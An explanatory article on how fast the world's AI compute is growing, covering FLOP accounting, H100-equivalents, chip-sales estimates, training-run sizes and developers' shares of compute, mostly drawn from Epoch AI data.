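# The threefold yearly growth of AI compute and what it means for training runs and running copies

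## What compute is and how its growth is counted

Compute is the calculation used to make and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The computing power available for AI has grown by roughly two and a half to three and a half times a year since 2022, depending on what one counts. AI companies use the added computing power to train larger models and to run more copies of existing ones. Better algorithms help with both because they let a developer reach a given result with less calculation. Researchers call physical compute multiplied by this gain "effective compute".

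### Operations and chips

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Authors often write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either quantity. Some also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while others count two. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts two, as chip makers usually do when they state speeds.

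AI chips are processors that multiply large tables of numbers very quickly, which is most of the work in a modern AI model. Nvidia sells the most; Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon also design them. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in late 2022. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales converts to about $25,000 each.

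In the H100's datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for numbers stored in 16 binary digits (16-bit precision). That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. NVIDIA states that speeds are half as high without it, so ordinary ("dense") calculation runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

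Newer chips can do much more computation than an H100, so counting chips understates growth. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, so about 1.5 of them equal one H100e. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e at the start of 2026.

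The measured growth rate of compute depends on the unit. The power drawn by OpenAI's fleet roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Over the same two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the fleet's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100e. Computing power grew faster than power draw because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

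An H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, but chips doing real work fall short of that peak because they wait for data from memory and from each other. The share of the peak that a task achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50 percent for large training runs, so an H100 in such a run delivers perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s.

### Models, tokens and two rules of thumb

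A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. A token is commonly approximated as three quarters of an English word. During training, a developer has the model predict existing text one token at a time and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Running the finished model is called inference.

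Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Their designers divide much of the network into "experts", and the model sends each token through a few of them, an arrangement known as a mixture of experts. The parameters that take part are the active parameters, and they set the cost. Two rules of thumb, both of which go back to Kaplan and colleagues, cover most of the arithmetic:

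- training compute ≈ 6 FLOP × active parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 FLOP × active parameters, for each token

The 2 counts a multiplication and an addition, because the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. Training requires this forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because the training software has to calculate how sensitive the error is to the parameters and also to the inputs to each layer. The forward pass's two operations per parameter and the backward pass's four add up to the factor of six. Researchers still use this factor; *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of predicting how models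 improve with size, bases its compute estimates on it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about one of its models to apply both rules. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Training then took about

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

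A single H100 at 40 percent utilisation would need about 770 years for this, and 10,000 of them would need about four weeks. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give an answer 33 times too high. The estimate leaves out what DeepSeek did after this main phase, when it trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding and then merged their skills into one model.

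Generating a token with V4-Pro takes about 2 × 49 × 10^9, or 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens, around 750 words, takes about 10^14 FLOP, a tenth of a second of one H100's peak output. Together, the two rules imply that the compute used to train a model could generate three times as many tokens as the model saw in training, or about 99 trillion tokens for V4-Pro.

Developers often don't disclose the number of training tokens, in which case compute has to be estimated from the hardware. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. Multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the speed of an H100 and 40 percent utilisation gives 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The true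 figure is probably higher because Blackwell chips are faster than H100s.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing how heavily the chips were used. Even its "confident" estimates of training compute have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. For its "speculative" estimates, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, the factor is about 31.

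Both rules leave out the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones in view. This compute grows with the length of the text. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, it equals n/(12d) times the compute that the rules count, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For a model of width 1,600 with 1,024 tokens in view, attention adds about 5 percent. With a million tokens in view, the same model would use about 50 times as much compute on attention as on everything else.

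Today's models are wider and their attention takes less compute, but the 2-FLOP rule can still mislead when contexts are very long. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, with a context of a million tokens, needs only 27 percent of the FLOP per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs, although it has more active parameters. The rule alone would imply that V4-Pro needs more.

### The arithmetic of yearly multiples

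If a quantity multiplies by g each year, it multiplies by g^t over t years and doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. A quantity that triples each year therefore doubles every 12 × 0.693 / 1.099 = 7.6 months, and after five years it is 3^5 = 243 times its starting amount.

The threefold figure lies between two measured growth rates. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson reports that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.

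| Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 9.1 months | 30 months | 98-fold |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months | 243-fold |
| 3.3 | 7.0 months | 23 months | about 390-fold |

These rates give similar results over one year, but the first decimal place matters when a trend is extended over several. Growth of 3.3 times a year instead of 2.5 gives about a third more compute after one year and four times as much after five. Starting from 15 million H100e, five years of growth would lead to about 1.5 billion at 2.5 times a year, 3.6 billion at 3 times and 5.9 billion at 3.3 times.

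Conversely, an error that would ruin a compute estimate for a single model does much less damage to a growth rate calculated over a long span. Suppose compute triples each year for five years, and an analyst has the right figure for the first year but one that is three times too high for the last. The analyst would calculate that compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year instead of 3.

Some authors state growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 2.5 times a year is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, and 3 times a year is 0.48. These figures can be added across years, so five years at 0.40 make 2.0, a hundredfold increase. Percentages are easier to misread, since a quantity that triples has risen by 200 percent.

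A growth rate should also specify whether it refers to the compute stock or the compute flow. The stock is the computing power of all the AI chips in place at a given time, and the flow is the computing power of the chips added in a period, such as a quarter. If the world has 15 million H100e in place and adds 3 million over the next quarter, the flow for that quarter is 3 million and the stock at the end of it is 18 million. The two can grow at different rates. If the following quarter also adds 3 million, the stock grows to 21 million while the flow stays at 3 million.

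### Two meanings of "number of models"

When people ask how many AI models a given amount of compute can support, they may mean how many different models companies could train or how many copies of a model they could run at once.

Regulators tend to need the count of different models. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before its later training, is below that threshold by much less than the estimate's margin of error. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2030 ranged from 61 in a conservative scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different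 method and projected 45 to 148 models above the same threshold by the end of 2028.

Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It also includes only models that meet its criteria for notability. When it wrote, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and 156 of them met those criteria.

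Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A company with three times the compute will not necessarily train more models, though. It can train three of the old size or one that takes three times as much compute, and it may prefer to use the extra compute for experiments.

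The number of copies depends much more directly on compute. Once training ends, the model is a file of parameters that any number of machines can load. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running instance needs only a few dozen, and that twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies. Those few dozen chips usually process many streams of text at once. From here on, a copy means the model working on one such stream.

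The two counts can differ greatly. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, a leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 percent of its compute at the end of 2027. Under the regulator's count, all of those copies could be a single model. What follows is mainly about copies, and their number means little without their speed. The copies in the forecast think 50 times as fast as a person, so together they produce as many words as 50 million copies would at human speed.

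## How fast the world's AI compute has grown

The claim that AI compute triples each year fits 2025 best. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the combined computing power of all AI chips sold so far roughly tripled that year, to about 20 million H100e. The rate differs for other periods and quantities. The factors of 3.3 and 2.5 a year given above both measure the compute flow and come from Epoch AI's database of chip sales. The period for the 3.3 figure includes a surge in sales in 2023, while the period for the 2.5 figure starts after it.

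### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers mostly from financial accounts. Nvidia's accounts matter most because its chips provide over 60 percent of the total computing power.

Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. That revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent of this revenue for software and cloud services and divides the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors. For example, for the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion in sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, which was about a third of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by an average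 price to estimate how many chips were sold, and multiplies the result by the chip's speed relative to the H100.

For example, Epoch AI attributes about $23.3 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2025 to the B300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia introduced in the middle of that year. At $43,000 each, that makes 541,000 chips. Each counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents, for a total of 1.37 million, slightly more than the database's total for all chips in all of 2023.

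Prices are the most uncertain input. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set price ranges, such as $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The ranges also account for Nvidia selling some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip above the price of a bare chip. Uncertain prices make the chip counts uncertain too, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 461,000 to 638,000 chips for the B300 in that quarter.

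Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. These totals provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. The model's two errors partly cancel, and correcting both would add about 0.9 million H100e, or some 5 percent of the compute sold by then. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI had already raised its H100 prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit the disclosure. Epoch AI has also fixed a code error that set Nvidia's prices for those years higher than intended and so made the chip counts too low.

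Epoch AI uses revenue for AMD as well, but has to take other routes for most of the rest:

- **Google** buys its TPU chips through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue and divides by a price made up of production cost and Broadcom's profit margin.
- **Amazon** has disclosed a volume for its Trainium2 chip, which Epoch AI supplements with evidence from Amazon's large data centres.
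- **Huawei's** figures combine the estimates of outside analysts.
- **Cambricon** publishes the number of units it sells across all its products, which anchors a revenue model.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its Nvidia estimates as the most certain and its Amazon estimates as the least. In most of the 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, but some intervals are wider. The interval for Google's TPUv7 in its first quarter of sales runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips.

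As with estimates for single models, uncertainty of this size affects growth rates less than totals, because an error distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time.

### What the sales figures leave out

One such error comes from the database's coverage. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and at the end of 2022 for Google, but only in 2024 for AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Adding those three makes total sales jump even if no company sold more chips. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because it estimates that the three made under 10 percent of production in early 2024. In its table, however, they account for 232,000 of the 925,000 H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024, or 25 percent. If they had held that share throughout 2022 and 2023, the fitted growth rate would be about 3.0 times a year instead of 3.3. Their share in those years was probably smaller, so the correction should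 be smaller too.

The database also omits some chipmakers altogether, including Intel, Groq and Cerebras, as well as the chips that Microsoft, Meta and Tesla design for themselves. It also leaves out gaming processors, which some AI developers use.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. This makes little difference so far, because old chips are a small part of that total. The chips in the database from 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100e, about 8 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025. Even without them, the total would be more than 18 million H100e.

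The delay between sale and use matters more. A buyer has to install a chip in a data centre before it can do any work, and Nvidia may record the sale even earlier, when it ships the chip to a server builder. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said installation took weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two quarters.

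A delay also changes the growth rate whenever growth is speeding up or slowing down. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 data, makers had sold 5.0 million H100e by September 2024 and 16.5 million by September 2025. With a delay of one quarter, those amounts were in operation at the end of each year, so operating compute grew by a factor of 3.3 in 2025. This was somewhat faster than the growth in compute sold, because growth in sales was slowing and the operating stock still reflected the faster growth of a few months before.

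### The measured rates

Epoch AI's early 2025 estimate covered only Nvidia's chips, but it measured the compute in place more directly than the sales database does. Assuming that each chip starts work three months after its sale and lasts five years on average, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed computing power had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019 (90 percent interval 2.2 to 2.5) and had reached 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 4 million H100e. Changing these assumptions barely affected the growth rate. It stayed at 2.3 with an average lifespan of three or nine years, and was 2.3 to 2.4 with a delay of one or six months.

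That average combines years with very different growth. In the same estimate, the installed stock grew about 1.7-fold between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, and about 2.7-fold over the following year. Companies bought rapidly growing numbers of H100s during 2023, but most of those chips arrived late in the year or went into use in 2024.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, just as Nvidia was increasing production of the H100. Chipmakers sold about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a sixfold rise in a year. H100s made up nearly 80 percent of the later total.

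The 3.3-fold rate that Emberson reported in January 2026 includes this surge. Epoch AI calculated it by fitting an exponential curve to the H100e sold in each quarter since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The rate measures growth in sales, although Epoch AI presented it as growth in total computing capacity. The two growth rates are equal only when sales have grown at a constant rate for several years, and they had not.

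Epoch AI replaced this estimate in October 2026. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimated that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown within that period, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it when its fiscal quarter ended in July.

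Sales by a single maker can change sharply from one quarter to the next. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are faster, the computing power shipped grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100e. That is more than all makers combined sold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that this jump helped sustain the 2.5-fold rate.

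The most recent figure for growth in the stock of AI compute comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Total computing power, measured at 8-bit precision, grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. The 4.6× in the title is an estimate of growth in capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

| Quantity | Stock or flow | Period | Growth per year |
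|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in operation | Stock | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.3 |
| Chips sold each quarter | Flow | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 |
| Chips sold each quarter | Flow | 2023 | about 6 |
| Chips sold each quarter | Flow | since 2024 | 2.5 |
| All chips sold to date | Stock | 2025 | about 3 |
| All chips sold to date | Stock | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 |

The largest single sites have grown at similar rates. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the same rate as chip sales since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which matches the doubling time of the January 2026 estimate. Neither figure measures growth in the world's total, because a company can build a larger site by putting more of the world's chips in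 one place. The compute of individual developers can also grow faster than the total, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2025.

### How growth in the stock follows growth in the flow

The world's total AI compute tripled in 2025, although the amount added each year was growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that companies added 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024.

Let s be the share of the current stock that companies added over the past year, and let g be the factor by which additions grow from one year to the next. Next year's additions will then equal g × s times the current stock, and the stock will grow by a factor of

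1 + g × s.

If the stock has just tripled, two thirds of it is new, so s = 2/3. With additions growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow next year by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 2/3, or about 2.7. New chips will then be a slightly smaller share of the stock, 62.5 percent, so the following year it will grow by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 0.625, or about 2.6.

The table applies this to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, including 13.3 million sold that year. It illustrates the arithmetic and assumes that additions keep growing by exactly 2.5 times a year.

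| End of year | Added during the year (million H100e) | Stock (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53 | 2.7 |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 137 | 2.6 |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5 |

Growth in the stock falls towards growth in the flow and settles there. If the stock grows by a constant factor G each year, the new share s is 1 − 1/G, and the formula then holds only if G equals g. After sales growth slows, the stock therefore keeps growing faster than sales for a few years. After a surge, the stock grows more slowly than sales. In 2023, for example, quarterly sales grew about sixfold while Nvidia's installed stock grew 1.7-fold.

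Li's figure for mid-2026 fits the illustration well. If sales rise steadily through 2026, about 13 million of the year's 33 million H100e are sold in the first half, which brings the total stock to 33 million by the end of June. In Epoch AI's January data, the stock a year earlier was 12.6 million, so it grows by a factor of 2.6 over the year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these numbers depend on Epoch AI's chip sales data.

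For a forecast that starts from today's stock of compute, a factor of 2.5 or 2.6 a year is a better guide to recent growth than 3.3.

### Spending and price-performance

The compute flow is the money that buyers spend on chips multiplied by the computing power that each dollar buys, which is called price-performance. The growth factors of the two therefore multiply. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI finds that price-performance has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Together they give

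1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5,

which matches the measured growth in sales. The 90 percent interval for price-performance, 36 to 66 percent, gives a range of 2.3 to 2.8.

The exact match is partly luck, because capital spending includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI's figures for chips alone add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 percent in constant 2025 dollars. The 49 percent growth in price-performance is also adjusted for inflation, but the 70 percent growth in capital spending is not. Using Epoch AI's unadjusted figure for price-performance, 45 percent, still gives a product of about 2.5.

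The price-performance series and the sales data also measure chips differently. The price-performance series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. By that measure, the GB300 version of Nvidia's B300 counts as nearly four H100s, compared with 2.5 in the sales data, probably because it is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. Counting it as 2.5 H100s instead lowers the trend in price-performance to roughly 40 percent a year and the product to 2.4.

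An older and widely used figure is lower still. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, published it in October 2024, when Blackwell chips were only beginning to reach customers. Combined with the same growth in spending, it gives

1.70 × 1.30 ≈ 2.2.

In May 2026, Epoch AI was still using the 30 percent figure and expected 70 percent growth in spending to increase computing capacity by "something like 2-3×" a year.

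Neither average describes a typical year, because price-performance improves in spurts. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Annual totals from Epoch AI's data show how the source of growth changed:

| Change | Chip spending | Price-performance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | 3.8 |
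| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | 3.1 |

In 2024 the flow grew mainly because companies spent more, although the data slightly exaggerate the rise in spending because AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter them late. In 2025 better chips contributed more than higher spending did. The product for 2025 is higher than the 2.7 that Epoch AI measured in H100e, as expected, because the price-performance series gives extra weight to the B300.

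Average price-performance also depends on whose chips people buy. Google's TPUv6e provides almost six times as much computing power per dollar as an H100, largely because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays, which is the cost of production plus Broadcom's margin. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's much larger margin. When TPUs make up more of the total, as they did after Broadcom's shipments doubled, the average rises even if no chip has improved.

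If spending keeps growing by 70 percent a year, the flow would grow about 1.8-fold in a year when price-performance rises by 6 percent, and 3.4-fold in a year when it doubles. A slowdown before Rubin chips arrive in volume and faster growth afterwards would both fit this pattern.

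## Why training runs have grown faster than the total

The world's AI compute has been growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, but the compute that developers put into their largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 5. The two can diverge because the size of a run depends on how many chips one developer brings together and how it uses them:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration

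The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100e. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which develops the Grok models. If a developer trained one model on the whole site for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, at 40 percent utilisation, the run would take

(1.5 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

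This assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would double the total. Such a run is possible in theory but would be awkward, because Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the same site.

### The largest known runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the largest model in Epoch AI's table of training compute, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The Colossus 2 example is about nine times as large. The only other models in the table above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10^26, both released in February 2025.

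Some 2026 models are probably larger, but the estimates come from outsiders. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and considers Anthropic's Mythos 5 the likeliest example. Nesov reasons that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of data-centre power in late 2025 and could have spared 300 megawatts for one run, enough for 200,000 H100s. Three months at 40 percent utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic, then gives

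200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Nesov had to assume all of these inputs. If the developer used 16-bit arithmetic instead, the estimate falls to about 6 × 10^26, barely more than Grok 4's. Another forum page, *My picture of the present in AI*, contains the same calculation with the same assumptions, so it adds no independent support.

### Growth since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled only about every two years. OpenAI counted the operations in the model when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent. It could apply both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012 that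 was trained on two graphics processors for five or six days, and got 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI's best-known number, a 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, looks doubtful. Epoch AI's table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet. However, most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate training data, and the lower figure probably excludes those games. Even without AlphaGo Zero, early growth was very fast. Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years before, an average increase of 11 times a year.

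Growth slowed at some point after that. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted trends to the models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. It found growth of 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to 4.2 times after about 2018 (90 percent interval 3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI left out two AlphaGo systems because they distort the trend, and including them lowers the later rate to 3.3. Early experiments used much less hardware than researchers could easily get, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, beyond about 10^22 FLOP. This may explain the slowdown, though Epoch AI isn't confident that it does.

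The study found a similar rate among the ten largest language models, 5.0 times a year after mid-2020, although the interval was wide (3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI summarised all these results as "4-5x/year". As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. At 4 to 5 times a year, the largest run would have reached 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25.

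Epoch AI's current dashboard estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The rate appears to be near the bottom of that range for record-setting models alone. Grok 4 took 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 5.1 years later, which is growth of 4.2 times a year.

Evidence is sparser after early 2025. Epoch AI's table stops in September 2025, and many of its earlier figures for closed models are indirect. For example, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. The fivefold rate therefore describes 2020 to 2025 much better than 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in late November 2026, equivalent to using all of Colossus 2 for 90 days. Nesov's estimate for this year's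 models is less than a third of that amount.

### Spending on single runs

Better chips can't explain why training runs have outgrown the total, because they raise both. The difference is in spending. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of frontier training runs has climbed 3.5-fold a year, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending has grown 1.7-fold. Multiplying spending growth by the yearly gain in price-performance gave 2.5 for all chip sales. For the largest runs it gives

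3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2,

which is close to their measured rate. The periods don't match exactly, since the 49 percent gain in price-performance covers only the years since 2023. With the older figure of 30 percent, the product is 4.6.

A single run has therefore used a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed computing power grew 2.3-fold a year to 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in early 2025, which implies about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s when GPT-3 came out. Running at peak speed, all the Nvidia chips installed then could have trained GPT-3 in about an hour, while the much larger stock of mid-2025 would have needed about a day to train Grok 4.

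Nesov's estimates can be broken down by physical factor. The GPT-4 estimate relies on rumours that OpenAI used 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100.

| Factor | GPT-4 (2023) | Largest 2026 models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 22,500 A100s | 200,000 H100s | × 9 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 0.3 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^15 | × 3.3 |
| Gain from 8-bit arithmetic | none | twice as fast | × 2 |
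| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | × 1 |
| Duration | 3 months | 3 months | × 1 |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | about × 60 |

Training runs grew sixtyfold in three years, or 3.9 times a year. Over roughly the same period, from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, the installed stock grew about 14-fold (1.7 × 2.7 × 3, using figures for Nvidia's chips in the first two years and all makers' chips in the third). Runs therefore grew about four times as much as the stock. Eight-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of two, and the other factor of two comes from developers using a larger share of the world's chips for one run. The breakdown can't show whether runs became longer or more efficient, because Nesov assumes the same duration and utilisation throughout.

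### Developers' shares of world compute

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e.

To convert power into computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling shortly before. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt supports about 690,000 H100e. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s supports 1.2 million H100e. As OpenAI moved to Blackwell in 2025, its power tripled but its computing power grew 4.5-fold.

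The operating stock of all AI chips grew about 3.3-fold that year, so OpenAI's share of it rose from about 8 to 11 percent. This rise is less certain than the disclosures suggest. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. That method gives nearly the same result for the end of 2025 (1.64 million H100e) but a higher one for the end of 2024 (506,000). By this estimate, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold and its share of the world total hardly changed. Epoch AI prefers the estimate from power because it requires fewer assumptions.

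Epoch AI has end-of-2025 estimates for five developers. The last column compares them with the 16 million H100e that would have been operating then, assuming installation took one quarter.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
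| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100e. That was 22 percent of the operating stock, or 30 percent if installation took two quarters and only 12 million H100e were running. Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 30 percent. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are rougher because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and ads to show people, and Google rents out many of its chips.

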